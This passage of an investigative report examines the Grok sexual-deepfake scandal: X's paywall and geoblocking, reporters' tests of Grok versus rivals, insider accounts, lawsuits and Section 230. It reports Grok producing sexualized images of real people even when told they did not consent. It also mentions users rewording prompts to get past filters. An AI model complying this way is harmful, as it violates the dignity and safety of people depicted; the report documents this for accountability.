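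Many critics said that X was now selling the abuse. "X monetized the restriction rather than removing the capability," AI Forensics wrote. Futurism also complained that users could still make sexual images of strangers as long as they paid. The objection has some weight. At the peak in early January, Grok was posting nearly 600,000 images a day. If X had changed nothing else and subscribers had carried on as before, 22% of that, or about 130,000 images a day, would have remained.

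CIR shared this objection but also saw an advantage in the paywall. Subscribers have to provide billing details, so X can identify the person behind an account and could then punish repeat offenders or pass their details to the police. Banned users also cannot return as easily under a new name. CIR acknowledged that X accepts cryptocurrency, which makes payments harder to trace, but thought that even this would put off casual users. It wanted X to combine payment with proper safeguards.

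Several facts weaken the traceability argument in this case, though it is sound in principle. CIR found that only six of the twenty accounts that had made the most requests had joined in 2025, so most of the heaviest users were not hiding behind new accounts. They were also making their requests in public, and X could have suspended them without knowing their card numbers. Anyone who did want to stay anonymous could use the website for free.

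Traceability also matters only if somebody uses the information. xAI sued one user in July (Moon, 2026, *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes*). But the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, which collects reports of child abuse material in the United States, says xAI almost always leaves key information out of its tips about AI-made images. Harrison Dupré writes that this makes more than 90% of xAI's tips useless.

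The paywall made subscribers easier for X to identify, but it also made what they generated harder for outsiders to find, a drawback that neither side of the dispute emphasized. The Internet Watch Foundation, whose analysts had linked criminal images of girls to Grok in early January, told NBC News that it could not search for such material behind the paywall.

It is somewhat unfair to say that X was selling abuse, if that means it set out to profit from it, because a subscription includes many other features and nobody has shown how many people signed up for this one. But the paywall was a poor safety measure. *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that "a paywall changes who can request an edit," and the software still has to decide which edits to make. In a letter to xAI on 23 January, 35 state attorneys general asked for safeguards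 that did more than put such images behind a paywall, according to Caribbean Life's *AG James targets xAI over troubling Grok content*. They also wanted X to let people stop Grok from editing their pictures at all.

### The measures of 14 January

X announced the more important change on 14 January, saying it had taken technical measures to stop the Grok account from editing images of real people "in revealing clothing such as bikinis". The restriction was worldwide and included subscribers, so X no longer treated such edits as acceptable for people who paid.

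X's second measure was geoblocking, which switches a feature off only for users in certain countries. Grok would no longer generate images of people in revealing clothing for users in "jurisdictions where it's illegal", according to The Herald's *Elon Musk’s Grok faces global scrutiny for sexualised AI deepfakes* (2026). X and xAI did not name the countries.

That omission matters because the law varies between countries. In Britain it is a crime to share an AI-made image that shows somebody's breasts or buttocks without their consent, even if underwear or see-through cloth covers them. The US federal Take It Down Act mainly covers nudity and explicit sexual acts, so a bikini picture may well fall outside it. If xAI followed the letter of each country's law, Grok could still have given a user in the United States a picture that it would have refused to a user in Britain.

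A geoblock also depends on where the user is, not where the person in the photo lives. A British geoblock doesn't protect a woman in London if the man altering her picture is in a country without such a law. CIR's list of the twenty heaviest users suggests this would have been common. It gives a location for sixteen, and only two were in Britain or the European Union. The other fourteen were spread across the Americas, Africa and Asia. Twenty accounts are a small sample, and account locations can be false, but the abuse was clearly international.

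| Where people used Grok | After 9 January | After 14 January |
|---|---|---|
| Grok's account on X, which replies in public | Images for paying subscribers only | No edits putting real people in revealing clothing, for any user in any country |
| Grok tab inside X | Still undressed people in photos | Still undressed a male reporter |
| Grok app | Still undressed people in photos | Still undressed a male reporter |
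| Grok website | Still undressed people in photos, with no login | Still undressed a male reporter, with no account |

The announcement also left out some kinds of image. X had promised to stop edits involving revealing clothing, which does not obviously cover a sexual pose in ordinary clothes. Its promise to remove pictures was narrower than its promise not to make them. The statement quoted in The Christian Post's *AI videos of child sexual abuse surged in 2025* mentions removing CSAM and "non-consensual nudity", so X had not clearly promised to remove pictures in which Grok had already put a woman in a bikini.

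Grok still offered sexual images. On the evening of the announcement, Musk said that with its adult setting switched on, Grok was supposed to allow topless images of imaginary adults, as in an R-rated film, but not of real ones. To apply that rule, the software has to tell a real person from an invented one, which is easy if the user has uploaded a photo and much harder if the user has only described somebody.

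### How far the public images fell

AI Forensics repeated its measurement of the Grok account on 13 and 14 January. The share of images showing somebody in minimal attire had dropped from about half to under 10%.

The paywall alone cannot explain such a large fall. A paywall reduces the number of images, but it lowers the share showing minimal attire only if subscribers request such images less often than other users. Subscribers made 22% of the images before the change. If under 10% of theirs had shown minimal attire all along, about 65% of other users' images must have done so to produce the overall figure of 53%, and such a big difference between the two groups seems unlikely. xAI had probably begun to filter requests some days before it announced anything. Around 9 January, Horvath noticed that the public account seemed to be refusing to make sexualized images.

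The bikini craze may also have been fading on its own, and AI Forensics did not report how many images it examined the second time. Even a 10% share could be many images if the total was large. But the decline itself is hardly in doubt, because Reuters and NBC News also found far fewer such images on the public account in the following months.

AI Forensics found little improvement outside that account. As of 20 January, the day of Altman's remark, users could still make sexualized images of people with Grok. The group analysed 2,000 user conversations with Grok, and the overwhelming majority of the content showed nudity or sexual activity. It did not explain how it had chosen the conversations, so this is not an estimate of how people generally use Grok.

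The law may partly explain why Grok became stricter on X than elsewhere. AI Forensics argued that the EU's Digital Services Act applied to X but not to Grok's website and apps, and CIR saw a similar gap in Britain's Online Safety Act. The company therefore faced the most legal pressure over images on X, which were also the ones everybody could see.

### Reporters' tests in January

Soon after the announcement, a reporter at The Verge tried Grok with pictures of himself. Grok removed his clothes on request in the app, on the website and in the chatbot tab on X, all for free. Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men* suggests in its headline that xAI had protected only women. That is possible, but a test on one man's photos can't show whether Grok would have refused to undress a woman.

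Reuters published a much bigger test on 3 February in *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026). Nine of its reporters, six men and three women in the United States and Britain, uploaded fully clothed photos of themselves and each other and asked Grok to show the person in sexually provocative or humiliating poses. Each time, they used a made-up story in which the person was a friend, colleague or stranger who had not agreed to this. Sometimes they added that the person was shy or had suffered abuse.

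The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don’t consent* gives the results in full. The reporters made their first round of requests between 14 and 16 January and their second on 27 and 28 January.

| | 14–16 January | 27–28 January |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 55 | 43 |
| Sexualized images produced | 45 | 29 |
| Share | 82% | 67% |

In 31 of the 45 successful requests in the first round, the reporters had told Grok that the person was particularly vulnerable, and in 17 that they would use the picture to degrade the person. One reporter in London told Grok that a colleague had been abused as a child and would be humiliated, and later that he was in tears, but Grok went on producing images.

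Reuters could not tell whether the lower rate in the second round reflected a change to Grok or chance. With so few requests, a gap that large would occur at least one time in ten even if xAI had changed nothing. The first round also began on the day of the announcement, so some of its requests may have come before the new measures took effect. The second-round requests all came after that, and Grok still complied with two-thirds of them.

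Grok did not produce a sexualized image in 24 of the 98 attempts, but it called the request inappropriate in only seven of those. In other cases it gave no answer, returned an error message or showed a person who did not exist, so the 24 failures are not all evidence of working safeguards.

These results do not quite prove that X broke its promise, because its worldwide promise was about the Grok account, which Reuters noted was no longer producing images in the same numbers. The London case is harder to explain, because British law is among the stricter ones. If the reporter there used Grok after the geoblock began, the block did not work, did not cover Britain, or did not apply to the way the reporter used Grok.

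Reuters tested whether Grok would comply after a user had all but admitted to abuse, and it usually did. The test did not measure how many people were making such images by late January. A filter that looked only for certain clothing words might have missed some of these requests. But the reporters had said plainly that the person did not consent, which a system able to write essays can recognise.

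### Tests from April to November

In mid-April NBC News searched X for recent examples and found dozens of sexual images and videos from the previous month that showed real people, many of them pop stars and actors. Its article *Musk's Grok AI chatbot is still making sexual deepfakes* describes women whom Grok had put in tighter or more revealing outfits or in sexual poses. None was naked or appeared to be a minor. Grok refused or ignored many of the sexual requests the reporters saw, including direct requests for bikinis.

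NBC's figure of dozens in a month isn't comparable with the Center for Countering Digital Hate's estimate of 190 sexualized images a minute for early January, because NBC's reporters were looking for examples rather than trying to count every image. Even so, they judged that the number had fallen significantly. Genevieve Oh, whose hourly count had circulated widely in January, told NBC that Grok was probably still producing more non-consensual nudity than all other such tools combined. She gave no new figures, and her research was continuing.

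xAI asked to see what NBC had found, and by the next day most of the images had gone from X. That was a better response than "Legacy Media Lies". But the reporters had found the pictures with X's ordinary search box, and X's own staff could have done the same.

X then listed its safeguards, which included prompt filters, constant monitoring and frequent updates to the model. The month before, xAI had claimed less in a Dutch court, where it argued that it could not stop all abuse of its tools and should not be punished for what malicious users did. No image generator can stop all abuse, but whether a company should be punished depends on how hard it tried, and in December users had needed no tricks to make abusive images.

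Safeguards remained weaker on Grok's website. In June, WIRED's *Grok Is Still Hosting Sexualized Deepfakes of Famous Women* (2026) examined creations that users had made public there. They included full nudity and sexual acts, and showed celebrities and at least one politician, in styles ranging from cartoonish to photorealistic. InternetUA's *Grok створює сексуалізовані діпфейки попри обіцянки xAI* (2026) reports that some of the material disappeared after WIRED asked about it, and that Canada's privacy commissioner had not yet seen evidence that xAI's new limits were effective.

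These images were worse than anything NBC had found on X two months earlier. They also broke the rule Musk set in January, which allowed only imaginary adults to appear topless. WIRED was looking at a public gallery, so it could not measure how often Grok refuses such requests, but xAI was hosting the images on its own site.

By September, some attention had shifted from what Grok generated to what people uploaded. PCWPlus' *Bármit is mond Elon Musk*, a Hungarian report on investigations by The New York Times and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, said Grok was under tighter control but X was still failing to remove all the child abuse material its users posted.

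On 23 November, the day Virginia and Oregon sued, X's safety team gave its fullest account of the affair. It wrote that the people who made such images had been "working aggressively to circumvent our safeguards" and that the company had "acted promptly" to tighten them. The first claim fairly describes some of the users NBC came across in April, who had changed their wording to get past the new filters, but not those behind the original surge in December. AI Forensics found that "users did not need to circumvent the system" then, because Grok fulfilled requests made in simple language. The response was not especially prompt either, since 17 days passed between the picture of two young girls on 28 December and the measures of 14 January.

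X's description of what Grok refuses had also narrowed. In January X had promised to stop edits putting real people in bikinis. In November it wrote that Grok's protections were designed to refuse "explicit images of minors or real people", which would not usually include a bikini picture. X may not have meant to weaken its earlier promise, but anyone checking whether the company keeps its word needs to know which of the two statements they are testing.

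Grok's current behaviour is hard to describe precisely. Ofcom has carried out an audit, but since January reporters and researchers have mostly looked for examples and have not measured how often Grok complies. Virginia's investigators tried Grok shortly before the state sued and got inconsistent results, according to Popular AI. That fits the other evidence from 2026, in which the public account usually refuses a plain request to undress somebody, but a determined user can sometimes get a sexual image of a real person, more easily on the website or in the app than on X.

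### How ChatGPT and Gemini compare

Altman was criticizing a competitor, so it matters whether OpenAI's own image tool behaved better. The most direct evidence comes from Reuters, whose reporters gave the same or nearly the same requests to OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama. All three refused every time and typically added a warning about consent. OpenAI told Reuters it had safeguards and was closely monitoring how people used its tools. Meta said its tools would not comply with such requests, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, did not respond.

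Grok failed an easy test that three competitors passed. The Reuters reporters had stated that the person in the photo did not consent, which made their requests unusually easy to refuse. A user with bad intentions would be less candid, and Reuters did not test how the rivals handle a more careful request, so the comparison does not show that the rivals' tools are safe from misuse.

Concern about other companies' tools also predates Altman's remark. On 13 January, eight US senators wrote to X and other AI companies to ask about non-consensual "bikini" and "non-nude" images that their products had made, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *35 State AGs Raise Concerns About Deepfakes with xAI* (2026). The letter requested information and did not establish misuse, but the senators evidently did not think the problem was confined to Grok. Shortly after the paywall went up, CIR also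 warned that several kinds of AI tool could produce non-consensual intimate images.

CIR nevertheless thought the competitors' precautions made a difference. ChatGPT checks requests before generating anything and labels its images as AI-made. Google prohibits sexually explicit content in its image model, Nano Banana, and watermarks the model's images. CIR observed that people had abused both "far less visibly" than Grok.

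The word "visibly" matters because ChatGPT shows its pictures only to the person who asked for them. If someone had used it to make a degrading picture of a colleague, researchers collecting posts on X could not have known where the picture came from. Some of the difference in the tools' reputations therefore comes from how public each tool is.

But publicity had nothing to do with the refusals in Reuters' test, where Grok produced 74 sexualized images from 98 requests and ChatGPT produced none. NBC News also described Grok as unique among the most popular AI platforms in how far it had relaxed its limits. Virginia goes further, alleging in its lawsuit that Musk's companies "stripped out industry-standard safeguards", according to The Record's *State AGs sue SpaceX for Grok chatbot’s generation of non-consensual sexual images* (2026). The state has yet to prove that, and it has an interest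 in making Grok look exceptional.

Altman had a reasonable case against Musk on image generation. People could misuse OpenAI's own image tool in the same way, but it refused in the one direct comparison. That has no bearing on Musk's complaint about what ChatGPT tells people in a mental health crisis, because a company that is careful about images may still be careless about those conversations.

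## What insiders, documents and lawsuits say about the decisions behind Grok

Users asked for the images that flooded X, but several of xAI's choices had made them very easy to get. The company advertised a "spicy" video setting in August 2025. In December it gave everyone on X a tool for editing other people's photos, although users had been getting Grok to undress women since at least May. Nobody outside the company can yet show who approved the December launch or what they expected to happen.

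The evidence comes from documents that reporters have seen, accounts by former employees (most of them anonymous), and lawsuits. The claims in the lawsuits are allegations until proven.

### The warnings of 2025

In the spring of 2025 Kolin Koltai, a researcher at the investigative outlet Bellingcat, noticed that people on X were using Grok to undress women in photos. Maiberg (2025) reported the practice in *Grok AI allegedly misused to ‘Remove Clothes’ from women’s photos on X* for the technology site 404 Media on 6 May. According to Newcombe of Gizmodo, Grok would not show anyone entirely nude, but it would reply in the thread with a picture of the woman in lingerie or a bikini. Only dozens of users seemed to be doing it, but the practice was otherwise the same as in the January 2026 controversy.

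xAI evidently noticed, because later in May Grok was answering such requests with "I can't help with that", as Digital Camera World reported. Either the refusals did not last or they covered only some wordings. In June a post on X about Grok undressing women drew more than 27 million views. An anonymous person who worked with Grok's image generator told The Washington Post that such requests had been common since the spring and that Grok complied with about 90% of them. That figure is one person's estimate. The refusals in May are better evidence. They suggest that xAI knew of the problem, and could block at least the bluntest requests, seven months before it opened the editing tool to everyone.

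Employees also gave warnings, though only anonymous sources have described them. Two people told the Post that safety teams at X repeatedly warned managers that the AI tools could let users make illegal sexual images of children or celebrities. *Elon Musk’s xAI under fire for failing to rein in ‘digital undressing’*, Gold's CNN report of 8 January, quotes a source who said staff had raised concerns about inappropriate content with Musk himself. The Post's sources mentioned messages as well as meetings, so a written record probably exists, but nobody has published it.

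One of those sources also said that X mostly found child sexual abuse material (CSAM) by comparing images with a database of known illegal ones, a check that would miss new images made by Grok. Before letting people edit photos with AI, X therefore needed a filter that could judge what a new image shows.

Former xAI employees said in a 2025 Business Insider investigation that they had come across AI-generated CSAM on the company's platform, according to Tangermann's summary in *xAI Workers Leak Disturbing Information About Grok Users*.

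### Spicy mode

xAI released Grok Imagine, which makes pictures from written descriptions and turns them into short videos, in August 2025. Users could choose between four video presets called "custom", "normal", "fun" and "spicy". Early users found nudity somewhat tricky to get but possible, and it was unclear what safeguards existed, according to PetaPixel's *xAI’s Grok AI Lets Users Create ‘Spicy’ NSFW Images and Videos* (2025).

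The first time Jess Weatherbed, a reporter at The Verge, used the tool, it gave her topless videos of a famous singer, although she had not asked it to remove any clothes. Musk's argument that the user is responsible fits this case badly, because Weatherbed chose the "spicy" setting but xAI's software determined how that setting depicted a real woman.

Musk promoted the setting publicly, writing that month that "spicy mode" had helped earlier technologies such as VHS to succeed, apparently a reference to the popular theory that pornography drove sales of video recorders. His post is good evidence that xAI offered sexual content deliberately and for commercial reasons. Virginia's lawsuit quotes xAI's original promise that Grok would "answer spicy questions" that other AI systems reject, but this is weaker evidence because "spicy" probably meant controversial there.

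Campaigners objected within weeks. RAINN, an American anti-sexual-violence organisation, published *Grok’s ‘Spicy’ AI Video Setting Will Lead to Sexual Abuse*. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) and 13 other groups asked the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, to investigate. They noted in their letter that xAI did not offer spicy mode for photos that users uploaded (EPIC, 2025).

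That exception partly helps xAI, because it shows that the company tried to keep the feature away from photos of real people. But it also suggests that xAI understood the danger of such photos, which makes it harder to explain why, four months later, the company gave everyone on X a tool for editing them with so little protection.

Fortune traced the whole problem to the launch of Grok Imagine. But Grok Imagine's "spicy" preset made videos, while the January complaints were mostly about still pictures. The preset shows xAI's general attitude to sexual content, but it is weaker evidence of what the company intended the December tool to do.

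### What the documents show

The Washington Post obtained several internal documents for its investigation of 2 February 2026. In one, a waiver from spring 2025, xAI warned its human data team, which helps shape Grok's responses, that they would see "sensitive, violent, sexual and/or other offensive or disturbing content". Two former employees confirmed receiving the waiver. In a note from about the same time, human resources told staff to ask job candidates whether they would be comfortable working with explicit material.

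These documents are weak evidence by themselves, because a company that wants its AI to refuse pornography also needs people to look at pornography. Before joining xAI, for example, the engineer Devin Kim led a project producing training data that helped OpenAI's systems detect violent or pornographic material. He describes the project in Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight's *Complaint Kim v. xAI and SpaceX* (2026), which began his lawsuit against his former employer.

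Anonymous former employees told the Post about the work that followed, and their accounts make the waiver look worse. xAI had originally advised staff to skip sexual material so that Grok would not learn to make it. That advice had changed by summer 2025. An image generator worker heard that it was now fine to label AI-made nudes, and an audio worker said the team regularly trained Grok on sexually explicit conversations.

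The Post also verified instructions from Grok's website for Ani, an anime-style companion that xAI released in mid-2025. They told the chatbot to be jealous and sexually forward, while those for other companions focused on holding the user's attention. Together, the instructions are strong evidence that xAI used sex to keep people talking to its product. But Ani is an invented character, so they are not direct evidence about pictures of real people made without their consent.

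The system prompt that xAI published is more relevant. Virginia quotes it as telling Grok to "assume good intent" and saying that words such as "teenage" or "girl" do not necessarily imply that someone is underage. Eighteen-year-olds are teenagers and many people call grown women girls, so a filter that treated those words as signs of a child would refuse many harmless requests. But when Grok edits photos of strangers, the instruction favours the person making the request in doubtful cases, and that person bears none of the harm if Grok is wrong. It is unclear how much a text instruction to the chatbot controlled the image generator.

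### What insiders say about Musk and the safety staff

CNN based its claim that Musk resisted safeguards on one anonymous source with knowledge of xAI. The source said Musk had long been "unhappy about over-censoring" and, in the weeks before the surge, held a meeting at which he "was really unhappy" about restrictions on Grok Imagine. If that is accurate, he was pressing for fewer limits on image generation about when xAI opened the editing tool to everyone.

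Other anonymous accounts are similar. The Decoder summarises interviews The Verge published in February 2026, in which one former employee said there was "zero safety whatsoever in the company" and that Musk saw safety measures as censorship. These accounts cannot be counted as independent, because the same few people may have spoken to several outlets.

Ashley St. Clair, a writer and influencer who has a child with Musk, is one of the few to speak under her own name. She told the Post that Musk was "intimately involved" with Grok and had shown her messages asking engineers to make it more "based", internet slang for unafraid to offend. Her account is firsthand, but she was in a custody dispute with Musk and was suing his company. Wanting a more provocative chatbot also doesn't mean wanting it to undress people.

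According to two anonymous sources in the Post's report, xAI's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, while OpenAI and other rivals had dozens. This is the report's best-known detail. The Post describes the team as responsible for major dangers, such as users building cyberweapons, so readers cannot infer from its size how many people worked on sexual images.

A small group of senior leaders handled product safety and model behaviour. Three of them, including Vincent Stark, the head of product safety, announced in early December that they were leaving. Gold places their departures around the time of Musk's meeting but does not report their reasons, so her account does not establish that they left because of the meeting.

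Gold's source also wondered whether xAI still used outside tools to check for CSAM, such as those of Thorn, a non-profit. A Thorn spokesperson confirmed that the non-profit no longer worked directly with X, but this does not establish what xAI was using instead.

Kim's complaint, filed on 9 June 2026, contradicts the view that Musk obstructed safety work at xAI. Kim says he worked there from April 2024 until September 2025, when Jimmy Ba, a co-founder and his supervisor, fired him for raising safety concerns. According to Kim, Musk expected proper safety testing, but Ba ignored this. He says Ba called AI safety "useless" and remarked that "AI will kill us all anyway". Kim also claims that in August 2025 Ba misdescribed a new coding model to avoid tests that EU law required, until Musk intervened.

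The Daily Beast's *Musk’s Hitler-Loving Chatbot Maker Hit by Exodus of Top Staff* (2026) describes Ba as xAI's research and safety lead and reports that he left in February 2026. Kim's claims about Ba are unproven. Kim wants damages for his dismissal, and his case is stronger if the man who fired him was defying company policy.

Both accounts of Musk could still be true. Kim mostly raised concerns about racial bias, political bias and weapons, and Musk might well want tests for bioweapons and also be annoyed when Grok blocks images of bikinis. Kim left three months before the editing tool opened, so he has no first-hand knowledge of the decision to release it. CNN's source, though anonymous, is more relevant on this subject.

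As for the motive, two people told the Post that Musk had championed a measure called "user active seconds", which tracks how long people spend talking to Grok. During the scandal Grok reached the top of several app-store rankings, which Musk boasted about. Its average daily downloads from 1 to 19 January were 72% higher than in the same period of December, according to the market-research firm Sensor Tower. xAI gained from the attention, but the growth does not show that it planned the scandal.

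### The private lawsuits

St. Clair sued xAI on 15 January, five days before Altman's remark. According to Complex, she alleges that users got Grok to make sexual images of her, including some showing her as a 14-year-old. Al Jazeera's *Mother of Elon Musk's child sues his AI company* reports that she is suing over "pain and mental distress".

Others have brought class actions, in which a few people sue on behalf of everyone in the same position, if a judge agrees the group belongs together. An anonymous woman filed a *Class Action Complaint* (2026) against two xAI companies in the federal court in San José, California, on 23 January. According to CyberScoop, she alleges that xAI's executives knew Grok could make explicit images from photos of real people and left out industry-standard safeguards. Bloomberg Government's *Grok Maker xAI Faces Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfake Class Suit* (2026)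 quotes her claim that xAI "has chosen instead to capitalize" on the demand for such pictures. Three more plaintiffs, two of them minors, filed their own *Class Action Complaint* (2026) in the same court on 16 March.

By the summer, four people were pursuing one of the proposed class actions in San José, according to KQED's *Elon Musk’s AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit* (2026). Three are X users who say Grok altered their photos in the first five days of January, and all three reported the pictures to X. One of the three is a man, and another user counted at least six altered images in two days. The fourth, apparently not an X user, says somebody used Grok to sexualize childhood photos of her. Those images never appeared on X.

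So far the reported rulings in that case concern procedure. Judge P. Casey Pitts let the plaintiffs use pseudonyms and refused xAI's request to reverse that order. xAI also asked him to pause the case while related criminal proceedings continue and to move it to Texas. Since November 2024, X's terms have required users to sue there. xAI argues that the three X users accepted those terms by clicking "Got it" on a notice and continuing to use their accounts. Their lawyers reply that xAI has not produced a screenshot of either sign-up screen. They add that one plaintiff joined in 2009, when the terms did not bind users to later changes.

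Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, told KQED that X's choice of district is "a form of judge shopping", since the company is headquartered elsewhere. But xAI's position has some legal basis. Three judges in the San José court's district have already enforced the Texas clause, and Goldman says courts are inconsistent about updated terms.

Another lawsuit, reported in September 2026, alleges that xAI trained Grok on CSAM. This accusation is unproven, and it is more serious than a failure to filter requests. Only the training data, not the pictures Grok produced, could show whether it is true, because a model trained on adult nudity and ordinary photos of children may be able to combine the two without any illegal images in its training data.

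### The Virginia and Oregon lawsuits

Baltimore sued Musk's companies in March, accusing them of breaking the city's consumer-protection ordinance by promoting Grok as a safe, general-purpose assistant for everyday people (Insurance Journal, 2026). Virginia and Oregon took the same approach in separate but very similar lawsuits on 23 November. *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images made with AI* (Rankin, 2026) gives the fullest account of Virginia's case, and *Elon Musk’s SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images* (Silverman, 2026) gives the fullest account of Oregon's.

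| | Virginia | Oregon |
|---|---|---|
| Court | State court in Richmond | Multnomah County Circuit Court |
| Defendants | Several Musk companies, including SpaceX, X and SpaceXSI | SpaceX, X Corp. and two SpaceX Super Intelligence companies |
| Law | Virginia Consumer Protection Act | Unlawful Trade Practices Act |
| Alleged deception | False claims to have safeguards, including X's statements in January | False claims about safety features, and silence about known risks |
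| Other main claims | Removal of standard safeguards, a permissive system prompt, slow reaction to tricks that users shared openly | Too little testing before release, weak filtering, no adequate outside evaluation |
| Remedies sought | $2,500 for each wilful violation, an order to stop, surrender of gains | Similar, including surrender of profits |

Consumer-protection law punishes businesses that deceive or exploit their customers. The states can therefore compare what the companies promised, such as X's "zero tolerance" for child sexual exploitation, with what the product did, without having to show that a particular picture was illegal. Virginia also challenges X's 14 January announcement, because users could still make such images in Grok's app and on its website. Reporters' tests support that, but the announcement may still have been accurate, because X's worldwide promise covered only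 Grok's public account.

The states accuse the companies both of advertising Grok's permissiveness and of deceiving people about it. These accusations are not easy to reconcile, because a customer who signs up for a "spicy mode" should expect nudity. The states can answer that the companies advertised sex between imaginary adults but falsely promised that children and unwilling people would be safe. This seems right, but it means that the advertising of spicy mode, which gets much of the attention, is not itself the deception.

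Oregon cites a rise in reports from xAI and X to the CyberTipline, which the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children runs, as evidence of poor safeguards. The companies' combined reports rose 88%, from 116,850 in December 2025 to 220,234 in January 2026. The increase may reflect poor safeguards, but the totals cover every kind of suspected child exploitation on both services, including material that users uploaded themselves. They would also rise if the companies searched more thoroughly for such material.

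Virginia's request for $2,500 per violation could total a very large or a modest sum, depending on what counts as a violation. If a court counted one for each of a million Virginians with an account, the total would be $2.5 billion. The state has left the number to be proven at trial. *Oregon sues Musk company over tool on X* (Nanguneri, 2026) reports that Oregon wants the company to give up any profit it has made from the tool. That profit may be hard to calculate because the feature came bundled with a subscription.

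Both attorneys general say that weak safeguards were a feature. The claim goes back at least to the letter that 35 of their colleagues sent xAI in January, which said the ability to create such images "appears to be a feature, not a bug", according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General. This is a conclusion about intent, and repeating it adds no evidence. The letter also acknowledged that other AI platforms had similar problems and that third-party "bad actors" were involved, according to Kelley Drye's *35 State AGs Don’t Grok xAI, Issue Letter of Concern*.

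Rankin notes that both states rely heavily on investigative journalism. Their complaints therefore do little to confirm what the Post and CNN reported, and suggest that the states do not yet have many internal documents.

### The case for blaming users

SpaceXSI replied to the states with the same statement X's safety team posted, saying it had promptly tightened its protections against "bad actors" who deliberately broke its terms of service. It now screens every prompt before Grok makes an image and checks every image afterwards. It also reports offenders to the police and wants courts to punish them "to the fullest extent of the law". Musk had argued in January that Grok refuses illegal requests and that the company immediately fixes any exceptions, which he blamed on "adversarial hacking".

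xAI acted on this view in July, when it sued a South Carolina man whom police had arrested in February on charges of sexually exploiting minors. It alleges that he used Grok to create CSAM and so broke the terms of service, according to Brittain (2026), in *Musk’s xAI sues Grok user over sexualized ‘deepfakes’*. xAI says that he designed his prompts to defeat Grok's safeguards. It is asking a federal court in Texas for damages and a permanent order against him, as Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*, reports. The case is among the first that an AI company has brought against a user over what its own system made. Techdirt's *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok’s CSAM Problem, Sues a User* (2026) mocks the company's position in its title.

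The mockery is a little unfair. If the allegation is true, the man did something terrible, and bad software design doesn't excuse him. The company's usage policy also banned pornographic depictions of real people and any sexualization of children. The AI-detection firm Copyleaks found that the trend may have begun with adult performers who had Grok make sexual pictures of themselves, so not everyone who used it this way was abusing anyone. The problem wasn't unique to Grok, either. Gold mentions that researchers had found AI videos of apparent minors in sexualized clothing or poses on Sora, OpenAI's video app.

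Safeguards also have drawbacks. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told CNN that a company can scan images for children and make its AI more cautious when one appears. But this slows the system down, uses more computing power and blocks some harmless requests. A company may reasonably accept some risk to avoid these drawbacks.

Even so, user responsibility explains much less than SpaceXSI needs it to. The South Carolina case concerns somebody who allegedly worked to get around the filters, which users on X did not need to do around New Year. Terms of service also bind only a company and its customers, so a woman whose photo somebody else uploads has not agreed to release xAI from liability.

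The Consumer Federation of America (2026) argued in January that the images resulted from "foreseeable and purposeful choices" by individuals at xAI. The press reports of May 2025 are strong evidence that the images were foreseeable. There is good evidence that the company meant to offer sexual content with few limits, but only thin evidence that it meant to let people undress strangers. A court can hold both xAI and a user responsible for the same picture, so blaming the company does not require blaming users less.

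### Whether platform immunity protects the company

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided, so American websites are rarely liable for what their users post. If a man uploads a fake nude of his colleague to X, she can sue him, but Section 230 will usually block a claim against X for carrying the picture.

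It is less clear whether the immunity covers Grok's images, because xAI's own model makes them. The immunity covers only information from another provider, and the statute defines a provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing that information. The company can argue that Grok is a neutral tool, like photo-editing software, and that the user who wrote the request is the real author. The plaintiffs can reply that Grok generated the part of the image the woman objects to, since the user gave it only a sentence and a photo of her clothed.

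The plaintiffs' argument looks better. In 2008 the federal appeals court that covers California ruled against Roommates.com, a flat-sharing website that made users answer questions about their sex and sexual orientation. It held that a site loses its immunity if it materially contributes to what makes the content unlawful. Grok's contribution to an undressed picture seems more substantial than a questionnaire. A judge in San José would have to follow the 2008 decision but one in Texas would not, so both sides have another reason to care where the class action takes place.

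The law is unsettled, however, and Section 230 may protect X for some images but not others. It is more likely to protect X when someone makes a picture in Grok's app and then uploads it as an ordinary post than when Grok's own account publishes the picture.

Riana Pfefferkorn, a lawyer at Stanford University, told CNN that Section 230 has never prevented the enforcement of federal criminal law, including the laws on CSAM. Section 230 may also not block the states' consumer-protection claims, to the extent that they concern the companies' own promises. X wrote its 14 January announcement itself, so it cannot attribute that to a user. A plaintiff who overcomes the immunity must still prove that the company broke a law or a duty it owed her.

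### What pretrial disclosure could settle

Before a civil trial in the United States, each side can demand relevant documents from the other and question witnesses under oath. This process, called discovery, could replace much of the anonymous accounts about Grok with stronger evidence.

In July 2025, after Grok had praised Hitler, Stanford law professor Nate Persily told The Washington Post that the bigger question was whether the outbursts came from mass prodding by users or from flawed instructions by the company (*X ordered its Grok chatbot to ‘tell like it is.’*, 2025). The same question is central to the image controversy, and most of the answer is probably on xAI's servers. The company's logs could show how many of the people who got sexual images used tricks and how many simply asked. If most used tricks, SpaceXSI's account of January would look far better than it does now.

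Records from before the launch would matter even more. They could show whether xAI tested if the December tool would undress people and, if so, who read the results. Company messages could reveal what Musk objected to at the meeting CNN described and why the refusals of May 2025 stopped working. They might also show when xAI began to screen every prompt and image, a date its November statement leaves out. The screening either failed badly in December or was added afterwards, in which case xAI will have to explain why it launched the tool without it.

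None of this is certain to become public. A judge could dismiss a case before discovery begins, or pause it, as xAI has requested in San José. The parties could settle, and courts often let companies keep sensitive documents sealed. The state lawsuits may be more likely to lead to disclosure, because the Texas clause in X's terms binds X's users, and neither Virginia nor Oregon is suing as a user.

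## What the UK regulators examined and found

By early December 2026, neither of the two British regulators investigating Grok had announced whether anyone had broken the law. Ofcom, which enforces the Online Safety Act, had published one concern about X, which involved age checks on pornography and had little to do with Grok. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, had opened a broader investigation and apparently published no findings. Ministers and Parliament moved faster. In England and Wales it has been a crime since February to ask for a fake intimate image of an adult who has not consented, and since June to supply a tool for making such images.

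### What the Online Safety Act required of X

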